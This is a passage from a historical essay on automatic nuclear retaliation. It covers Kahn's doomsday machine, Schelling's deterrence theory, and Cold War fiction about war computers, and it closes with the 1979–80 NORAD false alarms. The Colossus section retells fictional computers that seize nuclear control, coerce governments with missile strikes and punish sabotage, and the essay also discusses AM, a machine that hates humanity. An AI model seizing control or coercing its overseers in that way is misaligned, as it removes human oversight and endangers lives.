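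Kahn said he had once avoided mentioning the idea for fear that some colonel would issue a formal requirement for the device. In two years of briefings, he found that almost all senior officers and officials rejected it. It attracted some scientists and engineers, who in his opinion thought too much about the strength of the deterrent. He argued that neither superpower would build one, because both had a great deal to lose. He worried more that a poorer or more desperate country might build one ten to thirty years later, when the technology might be cheaper, and he named China as the most likely.

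Many readers thought Herman Kahn was advocating the machine. "Does Herman Kahn really exist?" one critic asked, in a line The New York Review of Books recalled five years later. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague at RAND, gives a less flattering account of Kahn than the reprint's editors, who insist that he opposed such thinking more than anyone. In a book excerpt on the website of the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, Ellsberg stresses Kahn's claim that he could design the device, and that the work would take at most ten years and cost relatively little. The two accounts don't really conflict, since Kahn thought the machine was feasible but that building it would be a terrible mistake.

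### Threats that nobody can withdraw

The doomsday machine would fix a weakness in deterrence by retaliation. Once an attack has happened, retaliating kills millions more people and saves nobody, except perhaps by destroying weapons the enemy has not yet fired. A sensible leader might therefore not retaliate, and an enemy who expects this has less reason to hold back.

Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had also worked at RAND, gave the general form of the answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that people can gain in bargaining by giving up their freedom to choose. A threat works better if its maker cannot back out and the other side knows it. Kahn called this the "rationality of irrationality" and illustrated it with the game of Chicken, which he took from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Two cars drive at each other down the middle of a road, and the first driver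 to swerve loses. A driver who visibly cannot swerve will win if the other still can. Since both drivers have the same reason to commit themselves, they may crash.

A weapon that retaliates automatically is about as complete as a commitment can be, but it deters only if the enemy knows about it. The plot of *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) depends on a machine that its owner has not yet announced. The enemy must also be able to avoid triggering the weapon, which is hard to promise if the trigger depends on sensors that make mistakes. Schelling was interested in threats that merely raise the risk of war, and he did not conclude that the largest threat was the best. A country can believably run a small risk over a quarrel for which it would never deliberately destroy itself.

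In an article on accidental war, Schelling (1960) argued that accidents lead to war only through the decisions they provoke, a point that bears directly on automatic weapons. A stray bomb or a flock of seagulls on a radar screen matters because it may frighten a government into attacking. Governments would be frightened because striking first brought a large advantage, and each side knew that the other knew it. A government in that position would be choosing between starting a war and waiting for a worse one that it believed the enemy was about to start.

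Warning systems alone could not solve this problem. If a country's forces could survive only by leaving within fifteen minutes, its leader had to either launch on what might be a false alarm or risk losing them by waiting. The systems would also be useless if the leader was "too indecisive, or too wise" to act as fast as a computer. Schelling proposed removing the need to hurry, though a planner could have seen the same problem as a reason to leave the decision to the computer. If the missiles were in concrete silos or submarines, or the bombers were already in the air, a government could wait for better evidence. Its enemy, knowing this, would also have less to fear from waiting. Keeping bombers in the air might cause more accidents but still make accidental war less likely.

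Kahn agrees that a country needs either forces that can ride out an attack or procedures such as positive control, but adds that one side's precaution may look like preparation for an attack. The other side then takes precautions of its own, which seem to confirm the first side's fears. The Soviet delegate Arkady Sobolev had described this to the United Nations Security Council in April 1958. He said that if Soviet bombers also took off whenever a meteor crossed a radar screen, the Soviet and American fleets might meet over the Arctic and each conclude that the other was attacking.

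By Schelling's reasoning, the doomsday machine has the considerable merit of giving neither side a reason to strike first. Its owner can wait, because an attack cannot destroy the machine, and the enemy gains nothing by attacking, because the fifth bomb would set it off and kill him too. But Schelling's distinction between accidents and decisions assumes that someone decides. If engineers connect the sensors directly to the weapon, an accident can cause a war that no one decided to start.

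The machine would also destroy what Schelling hoped to save once a war had begun. He thought that after an accidental attack a government should care more about stopping the war than about revenge, and that its best means of stopping it were the weapons it had not yet used and the enemy cities it had not yet hit. He admitted that an enemy who knows he will be able to surrender may find war less terrible, and so may be slightly more willing to start one. He accepted that risk because he also wanted to deter attacks made out of fear, and an enemy who expects a careful response has less reason to panic.

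### An example with invented numbers

Kahn's objection and the case for the machine can both be right, because they are based on different measures. The probabilities in the following example are invented.

Suppose that without the machine there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a nuclear attack, and that the resulting war kills a quarter of humanity. The machine cuts the yearly chance of attack to 0.1 per cent but has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of going off by mistake, and either event kills everyone. If the yearly chance of war, *p*, stays constant, the chance of at least one war in 30 years is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰. Multiplying that by the share of humanity the war kills gives the expected share killed. The table also shows the effect of changing one assumption.

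| Case | Chance of war in 30 years | Expected share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 26.0% | 6.5% |
| Machine | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Machine that prevents every attack but can still go off by mistake | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Machine that never goes off by mistake | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| No machine, and a further 0.5% a year risk of accidental war | 36.5% | 9.1% |
| One machine on each side, each with its own 0.5% risk of a mistake | 28.2% | 28.2% |

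With the machine, war is less likely, but the expected loss is about two and a half times as high. An adviser who looked only at the chance of war would recommend building it.

The false-trigger rate affects the expected loss much more than the strength of the deterrent does. Even perfect deterrence would bring the loss down only to 14 per cent, still more than twice the loss without the machine. The machine would do better than no machine only if its false-trigger rate fell below about 0.12 per cent a year, or roughly one mistake in 800 years. No engineer could demonstrate a rate that low by testing. The radar at Thule mistook the Moon for an attack in its first week. Sensors that wait for actual explosions would be harder to fool, but those in the Bomb Alarm System were prone to errors.

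Kahn might have objected that the example is unfair because it includes accidents for the machine but none for ordinary forces, whereas he considered the machine less accident-prone than missiles and bombers. The fifth row gives ordinary forces the same risk of accident as the machine, and the machine still does worse. If the machine were added to those forces instead of replacing them, their accidents would also remain, and some of those accidents might set off the machine.

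The result also depends on how destructive an ordinary war would be. The machine has the lower expected loss if such a war would kill more than about 63 per cent of humanity. People who believed in 1960 that any nuclear war would end mankind therefore had less reason to object to the machine than Kahn did. He expected one or two hundred million deaths from the immediate effects, at most about 7 per cent of the world's population, which would make the expected loss without the machine less than 2 per cent. Multiplying probabilities by deaths also treats killing everyone as four times as bad as killing a quarter of humanity, though anyone who cares whether there are later generations would count it as far worse.

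The last row follows from Kahn's prediction that the Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine. Having two machines makes war more likely than having none, so the one clear advantage disappears.

Nobody knew any of these probabilities. Kahn wrote that no one could realistically estimate the chance of accidental war. He doubted that it was as high as one in ten a year, but thought that even one in a hundred would be unsatisfactory, because a country could not run that risk indefinitely. According to Wohlstetter, Kahn also reported that most people chose a defence that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack over an invulnerable one that carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war.

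## War machines in fiction, 1950–1966

Kahn's book on thermonuclear war sold 30,000 copies. *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel about an accidental American attack on Moscow, sold more than two million, according to TCM's *The Big Idea*. Most people who worried about automatic war in the 1960s therefore probably got the idea from fiction, and many of Ellison's readers had already encountered a fictional computer that managed a war or threatened to start one. The trouble in these earlier stories usually starts with a general, a broken part or a bad plan, and hardly any of the machines wants to kill anybody.

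### Three short stories

Kurt Vonnegut's "EPICAC" appeared in *Collier's* in November 1950. In the story, the American government has spent $776,434,927.54 on EPICAC, a computer covering about an acre that is meant to solve problems of strategy and supply for generals. It runs more slowly than it should until one of its operators, a mathematician on the night shift, tells it about a colleague who won't marry him because he is so unemotional. EPICAC writes love poems at full speed for him to give her, and falls in love with her itself. When the operator explains that a woman cannot love a machine, EPICAC burns itself out overnight. It leaves a message saying that it does not want to be a machine or think about war, along with enough anniversary poems for 500 years.

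EPICAC's complaint is close to AM's. Both can think and feel, and their builders let them use those abilities only for military work. But EPICAC wishes the couple well and destroys only itself.

Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) is much grimmer and closer to Gorrister's account of AM. In a nuclear war between the Soviet Union and the United Nations, the UN side is winning with "claws", small robots that cut up any living thing not wearing a protective tab. Automatic underground factories build and repair the claws and design new kinds, and people no longer go near them. The new kinds look human. One is a wounded soldier and another a small boy with a teddy bear, and soldiers who pity them let them into their bunkers. While hunting for a variety nobody has identified, one survivor shoots a man who was in fact human. An American officer then gives the last rocket to the Moon, where his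 own headquarters is, to a woman who turns out to be that variety.

Dick's builders, like those in Gorrister's account, lose control by letting a system grow without checking what it has become. Dick's robots don't merge, though, and the officer's last, bitter comfort is that they have already made weapons to use against one another.

In Isaac Asimov's "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), three officials celebrate a victory that everyone credits to a giant computer, Multivac. The chief programmer confesses that he made up much of the data because he could not trust the reports he was getting. The man who interpreted the results says he changed them because Multivac was short of staff and spare parts and no longer worked properly. Their leader had not believed the results either, and made the big decisions by tossing a coin. Multivac keeps its reputation because the men have not told the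 public any of this. They show the opposite of what psychologists now call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and Multivac does no harm because nobody obeys it.

### Red Alert

In 1958 Peter George, a former Royal Air Force officer, published a novel under the name Peter Bryant, titled *Two Hours to Doom* in Britain and *Red Alert* in the United States. *The Reader on Red Alert* (Allen, 2017) describes the plot in detail. Brigadier General Quinten, an American bomber commander who is ill but sane, orders his wing to attack the Soviet Union. He believes that the Soviet Union will soon have working intercontinental missiles, and that a lead of even two days would let it win a war. He compares himself to the mongoose in Rudyard Kipling's "Rikki-Tikki-Tavi", who breaks the cobra's eggs before they can hatch.

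The order is hard to cancel because only Quinten knows the recall code. His deputy, Major Howard, finds Quinten's argument for the attack nearly convincing. After Quinten kills himself, Howard works out the code from the general's notebook but isn't sure he should use it. He looks out of the window, sees someone covering a dead soldier with a blanket, and picks up the telephone to the Pentagon.

One bomber, the *Alabama Angel*, does not turn back. Unlike Howard, the American President knows that the Soviet Union has a "super bomb" that could destroy the whole world, and that its leader might use it if he lost a city. The *Alabama Angel* crashes and its bomb explodes well away from any town, but the Soviet leader still demands the destruction of an American city in return. The President threatens to widen the war. The Soviet ambassador, Zorubin, sees that the President isn't bluffing and persuades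 his own leader to give way.

Very little in this plot is automatic. One person starts the crisis, another finds the code, and a third talks the two leaders out of a war. The super bomb goes off only if the Soviet leader decides to set it off.

At the end Zorubin hopes that war will become pointless once both sides have missiles that "will automatically retaliate". The film historian Peter Krämer takes this as the novel's solution, and as a happy ending that Kubrick later reversed by making automatic retaliation the cause of the catastrophe. Allen disagrees, pointing out that luck played a large part in both the crisis and the escape, and that nothing in the novel guarantees equally sensible people next time. Allen seems right about the mood of the ending, but Krämer is right that a sympathetic character recommends the missiles. Zorubin may also only mean that retaliation would be certain,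 which was the ordinary argument for deterrence in 1958 and didn't require a computer to give the order.

### Dr. Strangelove

Stanley Kubrick bought the film rights to *Red Alert* and at first planned a serious film. According to *Truth Is Stranger Than Strangelove* (2004), he read more than 50 books, talked to a dozen experts, and found the subject so absurd that he made a comedy instead. Frame Rated's *Fail Safe (1964)*, a review of the rival film, suggests he may also have wanted to distinguish his film from a straight drama on the same subject. George and the satirist Terry Southern worked on the script with him.

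In the finished film, *Dr. Strangelove*, the general is Jack D. Ripper, who believes that communists are corrupting Americans' "precious bodily fluids". He uses Plan R, an emergency plan that lets a lower commander order nuclear retaliation if an attack has destroyed the normal chain of command. The President approved it after a senator complained that the American deterrent lacked credibility. The plan was meant to keep the Soviet Union from hoping to escape retaliation by destroying Washington. General Turgidson, explaining this to the President, concedes that "the human element seems to have failed us here."

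The 34 bombers are waiting at their fail-safe points when Ripper's order arrives. Once they leave those points, they need no further order to continue. Each crew switches its radio through a device called the CRM 114, which blocks any message that doesn't begin with the right three letters, so that the enemy cannot send a false recall. Only Ripper knows the letters. Turgidson reports that the Air Force is trying every combination, which will take two and a half days. Three letters give 17,576 combinations, so each attempt takes about 12 seconds. The bombers were two hours from their targets when they got the order, 35 minutes before his report, so there is time for about 415 attempts, which gives roughly one chance in 40 of finding the right combination.

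Ripper's British deputy, Mandrake, guesses the letters, and the bombers turn round, except for one that cannot receive the message. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador has revealed that his country has a doomsday machine. According to TCM's *Dr. Strangelove*, any atomic bomb dropped on Soviet territory will set it off. Kahn's imaginary version took five explosions to trigger. The machine will also explode if anybody tries to disarm it. The President's adviser, Dr. Strangelove, objects that a deterrent is useless if nobody knows about it, and learns, as EBSCO's *Dr. Strangelove* puts it, that the Soviets were going to announce the machine "next week".

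Nearly every system in *Dr. Strangelove* works as its designers intended. Plan R lets a general retaliate without the President, the CRM 114 keeps out false messages, and the doomsday machine detonates automatically after a nuclear attack. The designers had assumed that only an enemy would attack the system, so their precautions against Soviet deception protect the American general who attacks it.

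Keeping the doomsday machine secret is a mistake in *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), because General Ripper, though mad, plans for a war he expects to win. He tells SAC that his bombers will give it the best possible start and urges it to send everyone else in after them. He would have had much less reason to attack if he had known that a single bomb on Soviet soil would kill everyone. Even if the Soviets had announced the machine, it would still have been unable to distinguish an American attack from one stray bomber that the President has tried to recall and whose position he has given to the Soviet leader.

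In both George's novel *Red Alert* and the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a lone American bomber gets through and its bomb explodes in the Soviet Union. In the novel, the Soviet leader is furious but can still listen to his ambassador, and most people in the world never learn how close they came to disaster. In the film, the explosion automatically triggers the Doomsday Machine, which no one can stop and which kills everyone.

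### Fail-Safe

Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, two American political science professors, set their 1962 novel *Fail-Safe* in 1967. A hostile article in Time magazine summarises the plot. American radar detects an unidentified aircraft near Greenland, and SAC's bombers fly to their fail-safe points as a precaution. The aircraft turns out to be an off-course airliner, and the bombers turn for home. But a condenser, a small electrical part, has burnt out in a machine at SAC's headquarters, and the fault sends a "go" signal to one squadron of six bombers. The numbers on a box in the leader's cockpit match the crew's secret codes, so the order seems genuine, and the squadron sets off for Moscow.

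In *Fail-Safe*, unlike George's story, everybody in the chain of command is sane, and no officer wants a war. People still contribute to the disaster, because SAC has trained its crews to treat any voice message after an attack order as a possible Soviet trick. In Sidney Lumet's 1964 film version, the President and then the pilot's own wife plead with him by radio to turn back, but the pilot, Colonel Grady, ignores them both. *Fail Safe (1964) and Dr. Strangelove (1964)*, an essay comparing the two films, calls such obedient crews an extension of the faulty equipment. Frame Rated notes that Grady himself complains early in the film that the service is getting rid of "the personal factor" and will use machines after his generation.

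The President telephones the Soviet Premier, sends American fighters after the bombers, and orders his own officers to help the Soviet defences shoot them down. One colonel is physically unable to give the enemy secret information, even to prevent a war. When it becomes clear that at least one bomber will reach Moscow, the President offers to destroy New York himself, to prove that the attack was an accident. An American general drops the bombs on New York while the President's wife is in the city.

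The bargain makes some sense as a signal. A government that had planned the attack might well apologise and call it an accident, but it would not destroy its own largest city. New York had nearly eight million people. If an all-out war would have killed between 100 and 200 million, the sacrifice saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of that war by more than about 4 to 8 percentage points. The President cannot know whether it does, and he has already given the Soviet Union strong evidence of good faith by helping it shoot down American aircraft. Frame Rated argues that New York need not have died at all, and that the two leaders are trapped in the logic of deterrence. The result is uncomfortable because the humane President ends up making, and acting on, the same kind of calculation as the story's villain, Professor Groeteschele, who calmly compares 60 million deaths with 100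 million.

Lumet said that he based Groeteschele, a character in *Fail Safe* (1964), on Herman Kahn. The film's warning about machines comes from a visiting congressman, who says that if people give them too much power "they take over, they start creating situations". At the end, the Soviet Premier suggests that nobody is to blame, since a machine failed. Wiener had worried that leaders would use machines as an excuse in this way. The President rejects the excuse and says that both countries let their machines get out of hand.

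### Was it a true story?

Burdick and Wheeler claimed in their introduction that *Fail-Safe* was "unfortunately, a 'true' story". They wrote that experts agreed an accidental war was possible, that it became more likely as the equipment became more complicated, and that "the laws of probability" meant it would eventually happen.

The claim that accidental war must eventually happen fails if the yearly risk falls towards zero fast enough. To take invented figures, a constant risk of 1 per cent a year would make such a war more likely than not after 69 years, and a constant risk of 0.01 per cent would do so after about 6,900 years. But if the risk began at 1 per cent and fell steadily, halving every ten years as engineers corrected faults, the total chance of a war would never rise above about 14 per cent. Burdick and Wheeler had some reason to doubt that the risk would keep falling, since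 they expected the equipment to go on getting more complicated.

The *Time* article attacked the technical details. It pointed out that SAC had no such machines at its headquarters and no such box in the cockpit. Bombers would fly to their fail-safe points individually, and every pilot, not just the squadron leader, would need a spoken order before going further. *Time* concluded that the plot was "a complete reversal" of the real procedure, under which a breakdown in communications would bring the bombers home.

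*Time* was largely right about the equipment but unfair about the principle. The novel's bombers also turn back unless they receive an order, but that rule does not help when a broken part sends them a false one. The Bomarc's launch equipment had already shown that a fault could do this, though it would have been much harder with SAC's bombers, where officers checked the order at several levels. *Time* also assured its readers that only the President could order an attack. Eisenhower's secret instructions to senior commanders made that untrue, though the magazine had no way of knowing it.

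The philosopher Sidney Hook, of New York University, reviewed the novel *Fail-Safe* for the *New Leader* and called it "intellectually scandalous" and "morally objectionable". He thought it exaggerated the risks of defending the West so much that readers would overlook the greater danger from the Soviet Union. He then expanded the review into a short book, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy*. His colleague Kenneth Stern explained in an exchange of letters in *The New York Review of Books* (Stern and Brustein, 1964) that Hook wanted to stop a best-seller from spreading the idea that a bomber might start a war for lack of a safety precaution that SAC already had.

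The drama critic Robert Brustein, who had mocked Hook's book in a review of *Dr. Strangelove*, replied that nobody should write a solemn refutation of such a trivial novel. Hook (1964) then wrote to the magazine himself, arguing that many shoddy books had done harm and that *Fail-Safe* had claimed to be truth, not fantasy. Brustein's answer appeared beneath a letter from Josephson, Pickard and colleagues (1964), who had complained about his tone. He quoted Hook's prediction that if the novel's influence grew and the resulting hysteria led to cuts in American defences, the communists would become bolder and refuse to compromise over disarmament. He called this exaggerated causality.

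Hook was right that the novel deserved an answer, since it presented a disaster as certain. But his case depended on the safety of a system whose most important details were secret, so he had to rely on official descriptions. His prediction about disarmament negotiations was a guess about how readers would react, and he had much less evidence for it than for his criticism of the plot.

### The Air Force and the lawyers

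General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's chief of staff and a former commander of SAC, called the incidents in *Fail Safe* "deliberate lies", according to The Dissenter's *'Fail Safe' At 60*. He had encouraged Hollywood to make *A Gathering of Eagles* (1963), in which Rock Hudson plays a dedicated SAC commander. A caption on *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) gave the Air Force's position that its safeguards would prevent the events in the film. Lumet's *Fail Safe* (1964) ends with a similar official assurance, quoted in Murphy (2025), *Fail Safe (1964)*, that under a strictly enforced system of controls "occurrences such as those depicted in this story cannot happen."

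The Air Force also made its own film, *SAC Command Post*, in 1963 and 1964. Burr (2010), in *The Air Force versus Hollywood*, describes it as an attempt to show that no one could launch the bombers without authority. The film shows SAC's underground headquarters and explains the gold telephone to Washington, the missile-warning radars and the rule that bombers turn back without a "go" message. Some shots use paintings of bombers instead of footage, which suggests a small budget. Burr found no evidence that anyone ever showed the film. He guesses that a film about SAC's readiness for nuclear war no longer suited President Johnson, who was trying to improve relations with Moscow. He also notes that its omissions include how far bomber crews could act on their own and the secret instructions to commanders, which he compares to Plan R.

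The makers of the two films were meanwhile in a legal dispute, though accounts differ about who sued. TCM's *Fail Safe* says that George sued Burdick and Wheeler for copying *Red Alert*, and The Dissenter adds Kubrick to the plaintiffs. Film Stories' *Stanley Kubrick* says that Kubrick mainly wanted to delay the rival film so he could release his own first, and that he failed to get an injunction. The parties settled out of court. Columbia Pictures, which was already distributing *Dr. Strangelove*, also took over *Fail Safe* and released it about eight months after Kubrick's film. Critics liked it, but it lost money.

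The two novels have a lot in common. In both, American bombers head for the Soviet Union without the President's approval, the two leaders negotiate by telephone, and one of them proposes to exchange a city for a city. But a general orders the attack in George's novel, whereas a faulty part causes it in Burdick and Wheeler's. Frame Rated says that *Fail-Safe* grew out of a short story by Wheeler. That story appears to be Dissent's *Of Bombs And Men Abraham '59*, in which an acquaintance of the President's looks back on a crisis in July 1959. The title refers to the biblical Abraham, whom God tells to kill his son, so Wheeler may already have had the President's sacrifice in mind. But *Red Alert* had come out the year before the story, and the title alone doesn't show whether he had read it. The influence may also have gone the other way, since the film writer David Hughes argues that Kubrick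 based Dr. Strangelove on Groeteschele, a character in *Fail-Safe*.

### How close was Dr. Strangelove to the facts?

Many reviewers were unsure how to judge Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*. Bacevich (2023) recalls that Bosley Crowther of the *New York Times* called it "the most shattering sick joke I've ever come across". *The Purity of the Essence of 'Dr. Strangelove'* (Mitchell, 2014) quotes an expert at the Institute for Strategic Studies in London who said that the film's events were "impossible on a dozen counts".

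Opinion has since moved a long way in the other direction. In *Almost Everything in Dr Strangelove Was True* (2014), written for the film's fiftieth anniversary, the journalist Eric Schlosser reports that a senior Pentagon official had sent a copy of *Red Alert* to every member of a scientific committee that advised on ballistic missiles, and that Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara privately worried about a war started by an accident or a rogue officer. In the copy at Common Dreams (2014), Schlosser describes how the physicist Harold Agnew visited a base in Europe and saw German pilots sitting in German planes loaded with American atomic bombs, with only one American sentry with a rifle to stop them taking off. An extract in Isegoria's *The Truths Behind 'Dr. Strangelove'* quotes a top-secret memo that warned Kennedy, soon after he took office, that a subordinate commander who could not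 reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

The memo is the best evidence for the film's accuracy, because it describes the same arrangement as Plan R and the same reason for it. But the real instructions went to a few senior commanders, who were to act only if they could not reach the President. Ripper runs a single base and could reach the President at any time, but he cuts his own telephone lines to avoid it. A real wing commander would also have had to get past several people whom Kubrick leaves out. No one has produced evidence that the Soviets had a doomsday machine in 1964.

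The claim that almost everything in *Dr. Strangelove* was true is therefore too generous, but the film was more accurate than the official claim that such events could not happen. It correctly shows the planners' dilemma that a system able to retaliate after the President's death must let somebody else give the order. Lindley's (2009) teaching guide, *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie*, quotes the defence analyst John Pike's remark that the film contains everything there is to know about nuclear strategy, and calls it only a mild exaggeration. That seems fair for strategy, but the film is a less reliable guide to procedure.

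### Colossus

In D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, published in Britain in 1966, the American government deliberately hands over control of its nuclear weapons to a computer. The novel takes place in the 1990s, when the United States has become part of the United States of North America. Professor Charles Forbin has built Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains that controls the whole arsenal. The President is delighted to be rid of the responsibility and publicly announces that nobody can now take the weapons back from Colossus. He expects the world to be safer because a computer has no emotions and nobody can attack it. His announcement makes the kind of commitment that Schelling and Kahn had analysed.

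Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks for a connection. Forbin is surprised that it can take this initiative, but he thinks the request fits its job of defending the country. Guardian asks its own builders for the same thing, and both governments agree. The computers start with simple mathematics, which gives them a common language, and are soon exchanging theories that no human scientist understands. Jones thus explains how incompatible machines could communicate, a problem Gorrister never mentions.

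The governments fear for their military secrets and cut the connection. Colossus then fires a missile at the Soviet Union, and Guardian fires one at Texas. Both computers refuse to shoot the missiles down until the governments restore the link. The leaders give in, but too late to prevent explosions that kill thousands of people. The two computers then rule together. They have Guardian's chief designer killed and monitor Forbin with cameras and microphones.

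People continue to resist. Forbin pretends to have a love affair with a colleague, Cleo Markham, to exchange messages in private, and technicians try to disable the warheads one by one during routine maintenance. Colossus notices, explodes one in its silo, and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles as punishment. It tells Forbin that people will come to respect and even love it. He answers "Never!", but the novel ends with "Never?"

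The computer in *Colossus* controls missiles and was built to prevent war, which it does by threatening anyone who disobeys. No part breaks and no general goes mad. As in Wiener's example of the bottle factory, the builders gave the machine a purpose that was not quite what they wanted. They also made sure that they could not change it.

The film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, was released in 1970. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the computer as "emotionless, arrogant and practically omnipotent" and says that the two machines end up as a single entity. *Colossus*, an essay on the film, says that the American computer destroys the Soviet one after they merge their data, and takes both arsenals. Retellings of Ellison's story disagree in the same way about whether AM's three computers joined as equals or the American one absorbed the others. Some people may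 have taken the idea from the film, but this is only a guess.

### AM beside the others

| Story | What is automatic | What goes wrong | What people can still do | What the machine feels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "EPICAC" (1950) | Military calculations | Design: the computer has feelings that nobody planned | Carry on without it | Love |
| "Second Variety" (1953) | Killing, and the design and manufacture of the killers | Design: nobody supervises the factories | Hide, and guess who is human | Unclear, because the robots imitate people |
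| *Red Alert* (1958) | Very little | A person: a sane general orders an attack | Find the code and negotiate | Nothing |
| "The Machine That Won the War" (1961) | Strategy, officially | People: they falsify the data, and win anyway | Everything | Nothing |
| *Fail-Safe* (1962) | Sending the order to attack | A part: a condenser burns out | Help the enemy's defences, and give up New York | Nothing |
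| *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) | Blocking messages to the bombers, and Soviet retaliation | A person and a design: a mad general and a secret machine | Recall most of the bombers, but nothing after a bomb has exploded | Nothing |
| *Colossus* (1966) | Both superpowers' nuclear weapons | Design: the computer keeps the peace by force | Obey, or attempt sabotage and suffer for it | Apparently nothing |
| AM (1967) | The whole war | Design: the builders made a mind by accident and gave it no outlet | Kill one another to escape | Hatred |

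AM is the only machine in these stories that hates. He wants the five survivors to suffer, so nothing they do will satisfy him. By contrast, the people in *Fail-Safe* need only persuade another government that they are telling the truth. Forbin's computer kills people when they disobey and mostly leaves them alone when they don't, so he can at least predict it. The harshest story about survivors before Ellison's may be George's last novel about nuclear war, *Commander-1* (1965). In it, a dictator takes over a few Pacific islands after the war, but he is human and will eventually die.

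AM's hatred also makes Ellison's story less useful as a warning about any particular equipment. An engineer who had read *Fail-Safe* could check what happens when a condenser burns out, and a planner who had seen *Dr. Strangelove* could ask how many people know the recall code. The only precaution that follows from Gorrister's account is to avoid making a mind by accident, and he doesn't explain how AM's builders came to make one.

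The resemblance between AM and Colossus is the strongest in the table, since both are defence computers that join their enemies and then rule or destroy the people who built them. Ellison probably didn't borrow from Jones's novel, however. The British magazine *SF Impulse* reviewed it in February 1967, and magazines usually went on sale some weeks before their cover dates, so the March issue of *IF* must have been at the printer's or in the shops by then. Ellison could have seen the British edition in 1966, but none of his accounts of the story mentions it. The *SF Impulse* reviewer praised *Colossus* for its handling of a theme that he already considered familiar.

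## False alarms and the Soviet Dead Hand, 1967–1995

When Ellison's story appeared in 1967, American planners expected their missiles to stay in their silos during a Soviet attack and those that survived to retaliate. By late 1979, the war plan also let the President launch the missiles before the first Soviet warhead landed. This made false alarms much more dangerous, and over the next four years American and Soviet warning computers produced several serious ones. As another way to cope with the short time available for a decision, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, better known as the Dead Hand, to send the order to retaliate if an attack had killed the leaders who would normally give it.

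### Firing before the warheads land

Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense until early 1968, opposed launch on warning. A witness remembered him furiously telling an Air Force general that the United States would never do it while he and President Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. In 1968, Strategic Air Command planners worried that Soviet submarines might explode warheads above American silos to keep the missiles from launching, and they called firing on warning "the best military answer", though a politically unacceptable one. Both accounts are in a National Security Archive document collection (2019).

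The main objection to launch on warning was that warnings were unreliable. Early in the Nixon administration, a White House analyst reported that half the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. The Defense Support Program satellites, in service from the early 1970s, were much better. They detected the heat of a missile's engines and gave 25 to 30 minutes' notice of an attack from Soviet territory. A 1975 RAND study estimated that Minuteman missiles could be at high altitude about seven minutes after a President's decision. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 who later became the best-known critic of launch on warning, recalled rehearsing it "a hundred times".

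On 1 October 1979 the Single Integrated Operational Plan gained an option called launch under attack, at first only for Minuteman missiles. The Joint Chiefs defined it as launching after a warning and before the first impact, which amounted to launch on warning. Its supporters argued that Soviet planners would be less likely to attack if they could not be sure the missiles would still be in their silos. A 1978 Pentagon study had accepted this argument but objected that although a President could decide in a few minutes, "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

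William Odom, an Army officer on the White House national security staff, wanted to remove the option to launch on warning. He wrote that American warning sensors were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the missiles had begun. The missiles would also be aimed at silos that the Soviet Union had already emptied, and their explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a second wave. His memo probably went no further than his boss. President Reagan's later directive said that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners unsure.

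### Test data, 9 November 1979

Less than six weeks after the new option took effect, NORAD's screens in Cheyenne Mountain showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. Screens at the Pentagon's command centre and its reserve in Maryland also showed a massive strike on the American command system and nuclear forces, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Minuteman control rooms received a preliminary warning, and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the President's flying command post, without the President aboard.

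Accounts differ on how long the doubt lasted, probably because they measure different things. The false data ran for three minutes. According to an official account released by the National Security Archive, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within sixty seconds because they also received data directly from the sensors. A conference of senior officers dismissed the threat in under six minutes. NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The Union of Concerned Scientists identifies the deciding evidence as the satellites' failure to confirm any missiles.

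Software that simulated a Soviet attack, which was being used to test NORAD's computers, had somehow reached the live display. The Pentagon wrongly told reporters that somebody had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The computer system had been in development since 1968 and came into use only that year.

Five days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried about press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply was insulting. He wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

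### Twos instead of zeros, June 1980

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), counts the telephone conferences that command posts held to interpret what the system detected. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 147 conferences, nearly two a week, about detections that might threaten North America, and 3,703 routine conferences about other events. If the NORAD commander thought a threat possible, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference", which happened four times. The third level, a "missile attack conference" that includes the President, had never taken place.

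One of the four was on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon rang Odom at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as saying the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

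At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC's headquarters showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Next, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

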